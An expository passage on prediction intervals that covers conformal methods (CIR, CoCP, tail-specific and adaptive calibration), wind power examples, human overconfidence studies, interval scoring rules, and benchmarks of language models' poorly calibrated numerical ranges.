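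Building and searching histograms takes a lot of computing, so Guo, Luo and Zhou (2026), in *Fast Conformal Prediction using Conditional Interquantile Intervals*, work with quantiles directly. Their model estimates evenly spaced quantiles, which divide the possible outcomes into bins of equal probability. Outcomes are densest where the bins are narrowest. With ten bins, the helpline's first two run from 0 to 1.1 minutes and from 1.1 to 2.2, the ninth runs from 16.1 to 23.0, and the tenth holds everything longer.

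For each calibration call, the forecaster starts with the narrowest bin and keeps adding the narrower of the two neighbouring bins until they contain the actual wait. The score is the number of bins used. A wait of 8 minutes needs six bins. The usual calibration rule then picks one number of bins for all new callers. If that number is nine, the next caller's interval is 0 to 23.0 minutes, which is exactly the shortest interval.

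Because many calls have the same number of bins, the method covers slightly too much, by about half a percentage point with 100 bins. Guo and colleagues' refined version, CIR+, breaks these ties using the width of the last bin.

Su and colleagues avoid estimating the whole distribution. Their method, CoCP, learns a centre and a radius for each case, and uses the fact that an interval gets shorter when its centre moves towards the denser end. It alternates between two steps:

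- In the radius step, the centre stays fixed. A model learns the 90% quantile of the distance between outcome and centre, which takes a single pinball loss.
- In the centre step, the radius stays fixed. The centre moves to where the interval catches more outcomes. A smooth curve replaces the hit-or-miss count, because a neural network can't learn from a count that jumps.

The helpline's central interval is centred at 15.2 minutes with a radius of 14.7. If both steps are exact, the centre step moves the interval to 0–29.4 minutes, which covers 94.7% of waits. This is more coverage than necessary, so the radius step reduces the radius to 14.3 and the width from 29.4 to 28.5. Two more rounds reduce the width to 27.7 and then 27.0, and further rounds bring it closer to 23.0.

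Su and colleagues train the centre and the radius on different parts of the data, repeat this over several splits and average the results. They then apply split conformal calibration, which divides each held-out outcome's distance from its predicted centre by its predicted radius and takes the usual conformal quantile of these ratios. If that quantile is 1.04, every radius grows by 4%.

With balanced ends, small errors in the centre also hardly affect coverage. Suppose an estimation error shifts the interval for the repair bill up by $10. The shortest interval loses about as many bills at the bottom as it gains at the top, so its coverage falls by less than 0.02 percentage points. The central interval's coverage falls by half a percentage point, because bills are much denser at its lower end than at its upper end.

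### Widths and coverage in the benchmarks

Guo and colleagues compared the methods on simulated data with 5,000 cases, half for training and half for calibration. They varied the skewness by flipping the sign of some outcomes at random. Every method covered between 90.0% and 90.7% of outcomes, so their widths can be compared directly.

| Skewness | Conformalised quantile regression | Histogram method | Guo and colleagues' CIR | CIR+ |
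|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.66 | 5.95 | 5.63 | 5.90 | 5.72 |
| 1.71 | 5.44 | 4.79 | 5.11 | 4.87 |
| 2.70 | 5.35 | 3.39 | 3.78 | 3.64 |

The histogram method's intervals were 5% narrower than those from conformalised quantile regression at the lowest skewness and 37% narrower at the highest, but the method took about 150 times as long per case as CIR. At the highest skewness, increasing the sample from 500 to 5,000 cases narrowed the histogram intervals from 3.67 to 3.39. The quantile regression intervals widened slightly, from 5.17 to 5.35, and more data can't remove the part of their width that comes from using equal tails.

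Su and colleagues used 20,000 simulated cases with a known distribution, so they could compute the true shortest interval. They gave every method the same small neural network.

| Data | Conformalised quantile regression | Histogram method | CoCP | True shortest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, normal errors | 1.60 | 1.62 | 1.60 | 1.59 |
| Simulated, lognormal errors | 1.11 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
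| Simulated, exponential errors | 1.43 | 1.17 | 1.13 | 1.11 |
| Bicycle hire | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.61 | unknown |
| Protein structure | 1.53 | 1.51 | 1.42 | unknown |
| Blog comments | 2.79 | 2.55 | 2.70 | unknown |
| House prices | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.52 | unknown |

With exponential errors, CoCP's intervals were 21% narrower than those of conformalised quantile regression, close to the theoretical maximum of 22% for this distribution. With normal errors, the central interval is already the shortest, so no reduction was possible.

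The narrower intervals did not have worse conditional coverage. In the exponential simulation, coverage for a given case differed from 90% by 1.6 percentage points on average with conformalised quantile regression, 1.1 with the histogram method and 0.8 with CoCP. On the bicycle data, all three methods covered about 90% of outcomes overall, but in the worst group of similar cases they covered 76%, 79% and 80%, respectively. Conformal calibration does not guarantee coverage within such groups.

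CoCP was the narrowest method on five of the seven real datasets, and the histogram method was narrowest on the other two. On the blog data, the histogram method also covered more outcomes, 90.9% against 89.9%. On the superconductor data, though, the histogram method's intervals were 9% wider than those of conformalised quantile regression, so estimating a whole distribution can make intervals wider.

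The quantile method recovers part of the gain when its tails are allowed to be unequal. Tuning the tail split on validation data, Su and colleagues found that it improved substantially on skewed outcomes, but CoCP's intervals were still narrower on nine of ten datasets. CoCP takes longer to train. On one set of Facebook posts, it took about 1,844 seconds, against 66 for conformalised quantile regression, though a faster version of CoCP took 463. The result that CoCP gives the shortest intervals also assumes a single-peaked distribution.

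Neither benchmark reports how far the missed outcomes fell outside the intervals. A method can reduce its average width by leaving out the long tail, so these tables can't show which method would have the best interval score.

### Correct total coverage, uneven tails

An investor who uses the lower end of an interval as a worst case cares about how often returns fall below it, but a 90% coverage guarantee doesn't control how the misses are split between the two ends. Cuonzo and Deliu (2026), in *Conformal Prediction Intervals with Tail-Specific Guarantees*, therefore calibrate each end separately. For a 90% interval, they set a lower limit that at most 5% of outcomes fall below and an upper limit that at most 5% exceed. The two miss rates can also differ, such as 2% below and 8% above.

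They simulated 3,000 observations 500 times. These are the results for intervals that start from a point forecast:

| Errors | Calibration | Total coverage | Outcomes above the lower end | Outcomes below the upper end | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Standard | 90.3% | 95.2% | 95.2% | 3.34 |
| Normal | Each tail separately | 90.4% | 95.2% | 95.2% | 3.35 |
| Long lower tail | Standard | 90.5% | 90.5% | 100% | 2.29 |
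| Long lower tail | Each tail separately | 91.1% | 95.2% | 95.9% | 2.63 |

In the skewed case, the standard interval had the right total coverage, but practically every miss was below it, so outcomes fell below the lower end almost twice as often as the investor would expect. Separate calibration fixed this and made the interval 15% wider. Across the scores and settings tested, the increase on skewed data was between 13% and 19%, as long as the scores could be negative. When negative scores were replaced with zero, calibration could widen an interval but never narrow it, and the intervals on skewed data became 38% wider than the standard ones.

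Cuonzo and Deliu describe the separately calibrated intervals as slightly wider than the standard ones and connect this to a gap in their coverage bounds. But in their results for skewed data with dependence over time, the separately calibrated intervals were 18% wider, although total coverage was nearly the same (90.2%, against 90.1% for the standard intervals). The extra width therefore comes mostly from requiring equal tails in a skewed distribution. The standard intervals were narrower because, like shortest intervals, they put their misses in the long tail.

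Marques and Graziadei respond to skewness in the opposite way and use it to narrow the interval. They train three models. One predicts the outcome, μ, another predicts the typical size of the error, σ, and a third predicts a tilt, γ, from the direction of past errors. The interval runs from

μ − rσe^(−γ) to μ + rσe^γ,

where calibration sets r. For a caller with μ = 8, σ = 4, γ = 0.5 and r = 1.5, the interval extends 3.6 minutes below the prediction and 9.9 above it, from 4.4 to 17.9 minutes. With no tilt it would run from 2 to 14. At the same r, tilting always widens an interval, here by 13%. It saves width only if the tilted intervals fit the data well enough for calibration to choose a smaller r.

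At 90% nominal coverage, the tilted intervals were narrower than the symmetric ones on all seven datasets, by 3% (diamond prices) to 18% (a steel plant's energy use), and they covered between 88.7% and 91.0% of outcomes. They were also much narrower than those of conformalised quantile regression, but that comparison is weak evidence about skewness, because the quantile method used a different kind of random forest with default settings and even the symmetric intervals beat it on every dataset.

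The tilted interval does not guarantee how often outcomes fall beyond each end separately. It is enough for a user who only needs to keep the share of callers outside the range to one in ten, but a user who acts on one end needs the separate guarantee, which makes the interval wider.

### When the data change over time

When errors cluster in time, past errors are not exchangeable with future ones. Adaptive conformal inference handles this by changing the miss probability α after every forecast:

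next α = current α + step × (target α − miss),

where "miss" is 1 if the outcome fell outside the interval and 0 otherwise. With a target of 10% and a step of 0.005, a miss lowers the working α by 0.45 percentage points, which widens the next interval, and a hit raises it by 0.05 points. Nine hits cancel one miss, so the level settles only when misses occur one time in ten. After many misses the working α can fall below zero, and the method then gives an unlimited interval.

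The long-run miss rate approaches the target whatever the data, but the guarantee is weak at first. With these settings, it ensures only that the miss rate is within 18 percentage points of the target after 1,000 forecasts and within 1.8 after 10,000. The actual miss rate is usually much closer.

Cuonzo and Deliu ran a refined version of this rule separately for each tail on daily returns of three exchange-traded funds, with a target miss rate of 10% on each side. For all three funds, returns fell below the lower limit too often under both a standard volatility model and ordinary two-sided conformal intervals. The separately calibrated limits came closest to 10%.

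Intervals with the right long-run coverage can still cover too few outcomes in some periods. Cho and Matteson (2026), in *Volatility-Corrected Prediction Intervals*, found that the 80% intervals of three time-series foundation models on daily bicycle hire covered close to 80% of outcomes overall, but less than 60% in some stretches of 100 forecasts. Errors were larger in summer, when demand peaked.

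Some conformal corrections react slowly to such changes because they depend only on whether a miss occurred. Quantile tracking, for example, widens the interval by the same amount after a miss of one bicycle as after a miss of a thousand. Cho and Matteson instead model how the size of recent errors predicts the size of the next one, and scale the interval accordingly. In one test, the moving-window coverage of the Chronos model's own intervals typically differed from 80% by 7.9 percentage points. Four conformal corrections increased this gap to between 9.6 and 10.9 points, while Cho and Matteson's method reduced it to 5.1. However, their method lacks the distribution-free guarantee and relies on its volatility model being roughly right.

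### The theorem that no valid interval has the shortest mean length

*On some practical challenges of conformal prediction* (Hong and Nasreddine, 2026) proves that no prediction interval with guaranteed coverage for every distribution has the shortest mean length, at any sample size or coverage level. Suppose such an interval existed and its mean length with 100 observations was one minute. For a quantity with a standard deviation of 0.05 minutes, the range from the smallest to the largest of 100 observations is a valid 90% interval, since it covers a new observation 99 times in 101. By a standard bound, its mean length is at most 14 standard deviations, or 0.7 minutes, which is shorter than the supposed minimum. The same argument rules out any other positive minimum.

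The proof shows that no single minimum length holds for every distribution, because less variable data allow shorter intervals. A known distribution can still have a shortest interval, such as 0 to 23 minutes for the helpline. The theorem is also consistent with the results of Sesia and Romano and of Su and colleagues, whose intervals approach the shortest length for each distribution as the amount of data grows.

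The proof doesn't settle whether one valid method could give intervals at least as short as every other method's for each distribution separately, but there are good reasons to doubt it. Any choice of conformal score involves a guess about the shape of the data. For example, a forecaster can use the wait itself as the score, which gives an interval from zero to roughly the 90% quantile. This interval is valid for any distribution of waits and close to the shortest possible when short waits are the most common, but it is far too wide when most waits are close to an hour.

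Hong and Nasreddine found similar results in simulations comparing three valid methods on samples of 100 observations. Each method gave the narrowest intervals in one simulation, and all had coverage between 90% and 92%.

| True relationship | Full conformal, quadratic score | Split conformal, linear regression | Fixed formula plus past errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 6.16 | 2.18 | 2.14 |
| Polynomial, heavy-tailed errors | 118.4 | 99.3 | 132.3 |
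| Exponential term | 18.2 | 21.8 | 19.8 |

### Wind power

Wind power shows why users might not want the narrowest valid interval. A wind farm's output can't fall below zero or rise above capacity, so its forecast distribution has a long upper tail on calm days and a long lower tail on windy ones. Running short of power also usually costs operators more than having too much, as Zhang and colleagues point out.

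The example is a 100-megawatt wind farm. On the calm day, the probability density falls linearly from its peak at zero output to zero at 100 megawatts. The windy day is the mirror image. As in the earlier reserve example, each megawatt of interval width costs $10, each megawatt of output below the interval costs $500 and each megawatt above it costs $125. At these costs, the cheapest interval leaves 2% of outcomes below it and 8% above. All the intervals in the table cover 90%.

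| Day | Interval | Range, in megawatts | Width | Expected cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | Shortest | 0 to 68.4 | 68.4 | $816 |
| Calm | Central | 2.5 to 77.6 | 75.1 | $829 |
| Calm | Cheapest | 1.0 to 71.7 | 70.7 | $806 |
| Windy | Shortest | 31.6 to 100 | 68.4 | $1,211 |
| Windy | Central | 22.4 to 97.5 | 75.1 | $945 |
| Windy | Cheapest | 14.1 to 95.9 | 81.8 | $885 |

The shortest interval is 9% narrower than the central one on both days. It saves money on the calm day because all its misses are cheap surpluses. On the windy day all its misses are expensive shortfalls, so it costs 28% more than the central interval, and the widest of the three intervals is the cheapest.

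Producers who sell their output in advance can use the earlier rule for choosing a single quantile from costs. *Wind Energy* (2013) applies it to the expected costs of correcting a shortfall and a surplus. If a megawatt-hour of shortfall costs $30 and one of surplus costs $10, the best offer is the quantile at level 10/(30 + 10), or 25%. On the windy day the producer should offer 50 megawatts for the hour, although the median output is 71. The rule works when each hour can be decided separately. If the decision also depends on how errors carry over between hours or sites, separate hourly intervals are not enough, and the producer needs a forecast of whole sequences of output.

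Forecasters can also narrow wind power intervals without changing how the misses divide between the tails. *Uncertainty of short-term Wind Power Forecasts* (2023) uses an index of weather stability to adjust intervals for the next 36 hours. Over a year of tests, the adjustment narrowed the intervals more than 63% of the time, and the average reduction was as much as 11.3%. The reduction comes from recognising which days are easier to forecast, so it applies to both central and shortest intervals.

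## How people and language models handle the trade-off

Many everyday ranges come from a person's judgment, without a model or calibration data. A friend who says a drive takes "4 to 5 hours" could have said "3 to 6 hours", which is more likely to be right but less useful. Psychologists have tested such ranges since the 1960s with questions whose answers they can check, and they usually find them much too narrow. In an experiment that Alpert and Raiffa first reported in 1969, students gave ranges meant to contain the answer 98% of the time, but 42% of the ranges missed it.

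### What readers prefer

People who receive estimates often prefer a narrow range that is wrong to a wide one that is right. In *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty*, Yaniv and Foster (1995) ran three studies in which participants ranked estimates. One question asked for the number of countries in the United Nations in 1987. Participants saw the estimates "140 to 150" and "50 to 300", learned that the answer was 159, and said which estimate was better. Ninety percent chose "140 to 150", which doesn't contain 159.

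Yaniv and Foster explain such choices with a model that adds accuracy and informativeness. They measure inaccuracy as the distance from the middle of the range to the truth, divided by the width. The result is 14/10 = 1.4 for "140 to 150" and 16/250 = 0.06 for "50 to 300", so the wide range is far more accurate by this measure. Informativeness depends only on the width, and it mattered more than accuracy for most participants.

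The interval score, where lower is better, can also favor the narrow range. If both ranges are 90% intervals, "140 to 150" scores 10 + 20 × 9 = 190 and "50 to 300" scores 250. If both are 95% intervals, the penalty for missing doubles, and the narrow range scores worse, with 370 against 250. The two tie at a nominal coverage of about 92.5%. The narrow range does well as a 90% interval because it missed by only nine countries. If the answer had been 200, the narrow range would have scored 1,010.

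### How often people's ranges contain the answer

In a second project, *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation*, Yaniv and Foster (1997) studied the people who give the estimates. They asked three groups of 43 or 44 people the same 42 general-knowledge questions. The first group saw several scales for each question, from a single range covering everything down to exact values, and marked the answer they would feel comfortable giving a friend. The second group gave 95% intervals, and the third gave a best guess and a plus-or-minus error.

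| Instruction | Ranges that contained the answer | Typical width |
|---|---|---|
| Answer as you would to a friend | 55% | 11.4 |
| Give a 95% interval | 43% | 13.2 |
| Give a best guess, plus or minus an error | 45% | 12.9 |

The friend group's 55% coverage includes answers on the coarsest scale, which always contained the truth. Without those answers, coverage falls to 46%. Asking for 95% coverage did not produce significantly wider ranges than asking for whatever width felt comfortable.

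To reach 95% coverage, the typical person in the 95% group would have had to make every range 17 times as wide, and even the best would have needed 5 times the width. If someone puts the US population at 200 to 260 million, a range 5 times as wide runs from 80 to 380 million, and one 17 times as wide runs from below zero to 740 million. If the errors had followed a bell curve, ranges about 3.5 times as wide would have raised coverage from 43% to 95%, so the factor of 17 suggests that each person gave a few wildly wrong answers. That factor is rough because, with 42 questions, it depends on each person's third-worst answer.

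The ranges were still informative, because people gave wider ranges on questions where their errors were larger. The average correlation of width with error was between 0.71 and 0.82 in the three groups. In the friend group, the truth was within one and a half widths of the middle of the range for 80% of answers. Yaniv and Foster suggest reading such a range as a forecast of the size of the error. Someone who names a decade for a historical event is probably wrong by less than twenty years, but the event often falls outside the decade.

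### What expertise changes

McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv (2008), in *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, asked 43 information technology professionals and 92 students at the University of California, San Diego, for 90% intervals on 40 questions. Half the questions were about the technology industry and half about the university, so each group was expert on one half.

When the answer was a percentage, the experts' ranges contained it 44% of the time and the novices' 41%. The experts' ranges were closer to the truth, which raises coverage, but also narrower, which lowers it, and the two effects nearly cancelled. When the answer was a quantity with no upper limit, the experts' coverage was slightly higher, at 43% against 36%. McKenzie and colleagues suspect that the students could not make their ranges wide enough for the industry questions, where the true answers averaged more than 27 billion.

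They then asked 136 other students to predict the results for the percentage questions. The students correctly expected the experts to give narrower and better-centred ranges, but they also expected those ranges to contain the true value about 75% of the time.

Earlier studies that McKenzie and colleagues review found similar results for professionals working in their own field. Önkal and co-authors (2003) asked currency experts and novices for 90% intervals for exchange rates a day and a week ahead. Coverage was between 40% and 56%, with no difference between the groups. Auditors in a 1982 study did much better, with 93% coverage for 98% intervals, but the researchers had trained them in detail and let them revise their answers. In one business case, an American manufacturer planned a factory around its marketing staff's range for future sales, but the range was too narrow and the factory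 could not meet demand.

### Do narrow ranges serve the listener?

Yaniv and Foster argue that people give narrow ranges because listeners want them. A listener can tell at once whether an estimate is informative, but often finds out only much later whether it was right. If speakers narrow their ranges for this reason, they should know that the ranges will miss the true value more often than the stated confidence level implies.

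There is good evidence that people know, at least in part, that their ranges are too narrow. In two experiments in *Subjective Probability Intervals* (2004), overconfidence almost disappeared when people judged how likely given ranges were to contain the answer, instead of producing the ranges themselves. McKenzie and colleagues report that when people estimate how many of their own ranges contain the answer, the estimate usually falls between the stated confidence level and the actual hit rate. Ackerman and Goldsmith (2008) let people choose how precise to make their answers, and those who knew little often gave answers too precise to meet their own standard of confidence. When "don't know" was an option, people could use it to avoid this conflict between precision and confidence.

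Other results are harder to explain by what the listener wants. People clearly instructed to miss only 5% of the time gave ranges about as wide as people imagining a chat with a friend. Yaniv and Foster take this to mean that the habit of being informative is hard to suppress, but the widths would also be similar if people could not tell how wide a 95% interval needs to be.

The way a question is asked also affects overconfidence. Soll and Klayman (2004) found that people were more overconfident when they gave a single 80% interval than when they separately gave a value they were 90% sure was too low and another they were 90% sure was too high, even though the listener was the same in both cases. According to *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy* (2020), Soll and Klayman suggested that people draw on more evidence when they have to produce several estimates. Haran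 had people divide 100% among ranges that together covered every possible answer. The intervals calculated from these probabilities contained the truth significantly more often than the 90% intervals the same people gave directly, or than their estimates of the 5% and 95% quantiles.

People probably give narrow ranges partly because of the listener, since they recognise a doubtful range when they have to judge one. The rest of the narrowness seems to come from how people build a range, and changing the question can reduce it. Overcoming Bias' *How To Survey Confidence* describes a format in which experts give a realistic lower limit, an upper limit and a best guess before saying how confident they are in the range. Their 80% intervals contained the truth 68.1% of the time.

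### Scores for practice

Practice also helps if people quickly find out how they did, according to *Overconfidence over the lifespan*, but everyday life seldom gives such feedback. Most experiments don't reward honest ranges either. Such rewards are hard to design, according to a commenter on *The case for overconfidence is overstated*, because paying people for being right encourages very wide ranges and it is unclear how much to pay them for narrow ones.

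For central intervals, the interval score settles how much. Garrabrant (2018), in *A Proper Scoring Rule for Confidence Intervals*, brought it to readers of the forum LessWrong as a rule simple enough for a trivia game. For a 90% interval, the player scores

−S − 20 × D,

where S is the size of the range and D is the distance by which it missed. This is the interval score with the sign reversed, so higher is better. Garrabrant recommends measuring both in logarithms, so that the lower end matters. Suppose a player estimates a quantity at between 1 and 1,000,000. Raising the lower end to 1,000 shortens the range by 0.1% on the ordinary scale, but by half on the log scale.

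One reader tried the rule on the price of a Canadian stamp, which was 85 cents. With logarithms to base 10, a range from 70 to 100 cents scores −0.15 and one from 50 to 100 scores −0.30. A range from 20 to 24 cents, which misses the price, scores −11.06. Logarithms work only for positive quantities, so another reader proposed a scale that is linear near zero and logarithmic further out.

Greenberg (2018), in *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training*, rejected both the linear and log versions of the interval score for an app that trains people to make calibrated predictions. In user tests, people expected a positive score when their range contained the answer and a negative one when it didn't, but the interval score doesn't work this way. It also penalises players who admit ignorance by giving a very wide range, lets one very bad answer ruin a total, and gives the same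 points whether the truth is in the middle of the range or at its edge.

Greenberg's Distance rule is for questions where the rough size of the answer is obvious, such as dates. Let s be the width divided by 100, and d the distance of a miss divided by 100. The score for a range from l to u and a true answer y is

The score is 10 × 4(y − l)(u − y)/(u − l)² × 1/(1 + s) if y is inside the interval, and −(2/α)d − s × d/(1 + d) if y is outside it.

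The first expression is close to 10 when a very narrow range is centred on the truth. It falls to zero as the truth nears an edge of the range or the range becomes extremely wide, so a player can in effect skip a question by giving a very wide range. The second is the interval score, with the width penalty reduced for small misses so that the score does not jump at the edge. Greenberg then widens each range slightly, so that a correct answer exactly on the edge still scores points, and limits the loss to 57.3 points, the same as for being 99% sure of the wrong answer to a true-or-false question. For quantities whose size is hard to guess, a second rule uses the same formula with logarithms.

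Greenberg acknowledges that neither rule is proper. A player can score more by giving a range much wider than the honest one. Suppose a player's belief about the year of an event follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 years. The honest 90% interval is the best guess plus or minus 16 years, which earns 5.2 points on average. Plus or minus 25 years earns 5.6, although the player is almost 99% sure that the event falls in that range. Beginners' ranges are usually too narrow, so a push towards wider ones mostly helps them. A player who kept trying to maximise points would end up with ranges that are too wide, but the app also shows how often predictions at each confidence level came true.

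### Estimation questions for language models

Language models also give ranges that are too narrow. Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Overconfident*, tested small, inexpensive models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI on 500 questions from FermiEval, their benchmark of rough estimation questions from a school science competition. One example is how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania. Answers are given as exponents of ten, so the answer of 13 means roughly 10^13 pennies. On average, the models' 99% intervals contained the answer 65% of the time.

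The models' intervals also barely changed with the level requested. The table shows the results for GPT-4o-mini, with widths and misses measured in powers of ten. The "log-probability" intervals come from the probabilities the model assigned to each possible answer, and the conformal intervals are the model's stated intervals, adjusted using separate questions.

| Nominal coverage | Coverage, stated | Coverage, log-probability | Score, stated | Score, log-probability | Score, conformal |
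|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 63% | 85% | 27.9 | 33.3 | 20.8 |
| 95% | 59% | 89% | 55.6 | 52.7 | 42.7 |
| 99% | 64% | 90% | 237.6 | 191.0 | 109.0 |

Epstein and colleagues propose that a model builds each interval from a random slice of its forecast distribution, as if that slice were the whole distribution. If the slice holds 65% of the probability, a 90% interval covers 58.5% of outcomes and a 99% interval 64%, so asking for a higher level hardly raises coverage. They prove that, if this is right, a user can recover the model's full distribution by asking the same question many times. For a 99% interval, the user takes the 0.5% quantile of all the lower ends and the 99.5% quantile of all the upper ends. This corrects for the slicing, but not for a full distribution that is centred in the wrong place.

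### Why widening can lower the score

At the 99% level, conformal widening cut GPT-4o-mini's interval score by 54% and the average score of the three models by 59%. As in the helpline example, widening improves the score while enough outcomes still fall outside the interval. When both ends move by the same amount, this requires a miss rate above α. At the 99% level, with 36% misses and a penalty multiplier of 200, moving both ends out by a power of ten at first adds 2 points for width and removes 72 points of penalty. At the 90% level, with 37% misses and a multiplier of 20, it removes only 7.4 points of penalty, so the gains were smaller.

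By the same reasoning, when all intervals are widened by the same amount, the average score is lowest when the miss rate equals α, which is also where the conformal adjustment stops. This holds on the calibration questions, but the result can be worse on new questions, especially at high coverage levels. With 500 calibration questions, the adjustment for a 99% interval is the fifth-largest miss, so it depends on a few unusual answers.

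Widening intervals worsens the score if the miss rate is already at or below α. If all the misses are on one side, half of the added width is wasted. Higher coverage alone doesn't guarantee a better score. At the 90% level, the log-probability intervals covered 85% of answers, compared with 63% for the stated intervals, but their score was 19% worse. Widening all the stated intervals by the same amount would have kept improving their score until coverage reached 90%, so the log-probability intervals must have been wide on the wrong questions or missed by much more.

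Good coverage after widening doesn't make the intervals useful. A score of 109 is what an interval spanning 109 powers of ten would get if it always contained the true value.

### Forecasting news events

*QuantSightBench* tests forecasts of real events. Its 1,000 questions have numerical answers that became known between September 2025 and January 2026, such as the year's silver shortage in ounces. The models could search about 320,000 news articles from before that period. All 11 models covered less than the 90% requested:

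| Model | Coverage of 90% intervals |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.1% |
| Grok 4 | 76.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 75.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 74.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68.0% |
| GLM-4.7 | 62.7% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 61.5% |

With 1,000 questions, the sampling error of each figure is about 1.4 percentage points, so the differences between models with neighbouring scores mean little. Within the OpenAI, Anthropic and Google families, newer models generally had better coverage. Developers have released more models since, so these figures may understate the coverage of current ones.

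Most models covered more than 80% of answers between 1 and 10, but less than 65% of those above 100,000. Part of this decline would occur even with perfect forecasts, because grouping by the true answer puts surprisingly large outcomes in the top group. But the answers range over many powers of ten, far more than a typical forecast misses by, so the models probably have trouble with large numbers.

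The benchmark computes the interval score on logarithms, and ranking models by this score gives a different order from ranking them by coverage. GPT-5.4 covered more outcomes than Claude Opus 4.6 but had a worse score, 7.32 against 7.00. GPT-5.1 covered slightly less than GPT-5.4 but had a clearly better score, because its intervals were narrower around plausible values. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave wide intervals that still missed often. With natural logarithms, a forecaster who never missed would score 7 if the upper end of every interval were about 1,100 times the lower end. A few enormous errors can raise the score just as much. If a model answered 25 of the 1,000 questions in millions instead of units, those misses alone would add almost 7 points to its average.

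Stating the 90% level in the prompt helped. Without it, GPT-5.4's coverage fell from 75% to 68% and its score worsened from 7.3 to 11.4. The change for Claude Opus 4.6 was almost as large. The people in Yaniv and Foster's studies, by contrast, gave intervals of much the same width whether or not they were given a level to meet.

### Does more reasoning help?

Many current models can do more or less reasoning before they answer. *QuantSightBench* compared levels of reasoning effort on questions that came with background information but no search tool.

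| Model | Coverage, low effort | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 77.1% | 78.4% | 76.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 65.4% | 69.7% | 72.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.9% | 71.4% | 72.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63.1% | not available | 65.0% |

Only Claude Opus 4.5 gained much from more effort. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) found no reliable gain. They asked eleven models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, for 95% intervals on 400 population statistics, such as the share of Americans who have smoked at least 100 cigarettes. The intervals contained the true value between 9% and 44% of the time. More effort made the intervals significantly wider relative to the estimates but did not significantly change coverage.

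The comparison is imperfect because models skipped different questions at different effort levels. At low effort, DeepSeek-Reasoner gave no valid answer to 89% of the questions because it used up its budget before answering. Hobor and colleagues argue that reasoning can't supply facts the model lacks. Model size mattered more than reasoning effort, as coverage was 42.6% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 9.5% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

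Conformal adjustment brought coverage close to 95% in most cases. Hobor and colleagues describe the necessary widening as two to five times, but their formula extends the interval by that many original widths on each side of the estimate, so the total width grows four to ten times. Some of this widening compensates for misplaced estimates. On American health statistics, the models' median estimate was 18% when the true median was 40%. Shifting the estimates upwards would correct that with less widening.

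Venkatesh, Kurapath and Melkote (2026), in *Algorithmic Blindness in Large Language Models*, asked eight models to predict how well four algorithms for finding causes in data would perform, and compared the predicted ranges with each algorithm's average over 100 runs. The ranges were often misplaced. They contained the average only 15.9% of the time, while ranges drawn at random contained it 36.5% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6, at 39.4%, was the only model to beat the random ranges. Venkatesh and colleagues stress that the models' ranges were 8 to 27 times as wide as the confidence intervals for the averages, but those intervals are very narrow because they summarise 100 runs. On artificial datasets, coverage fell from 20.3% for networks of 12 variables to 6.2% for networks of 60, even though the average width of the models' ranges grew from 2.6 to 18.1. The ranges widened partly because one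 of the measures counts errors, and larger networks allow more of them.
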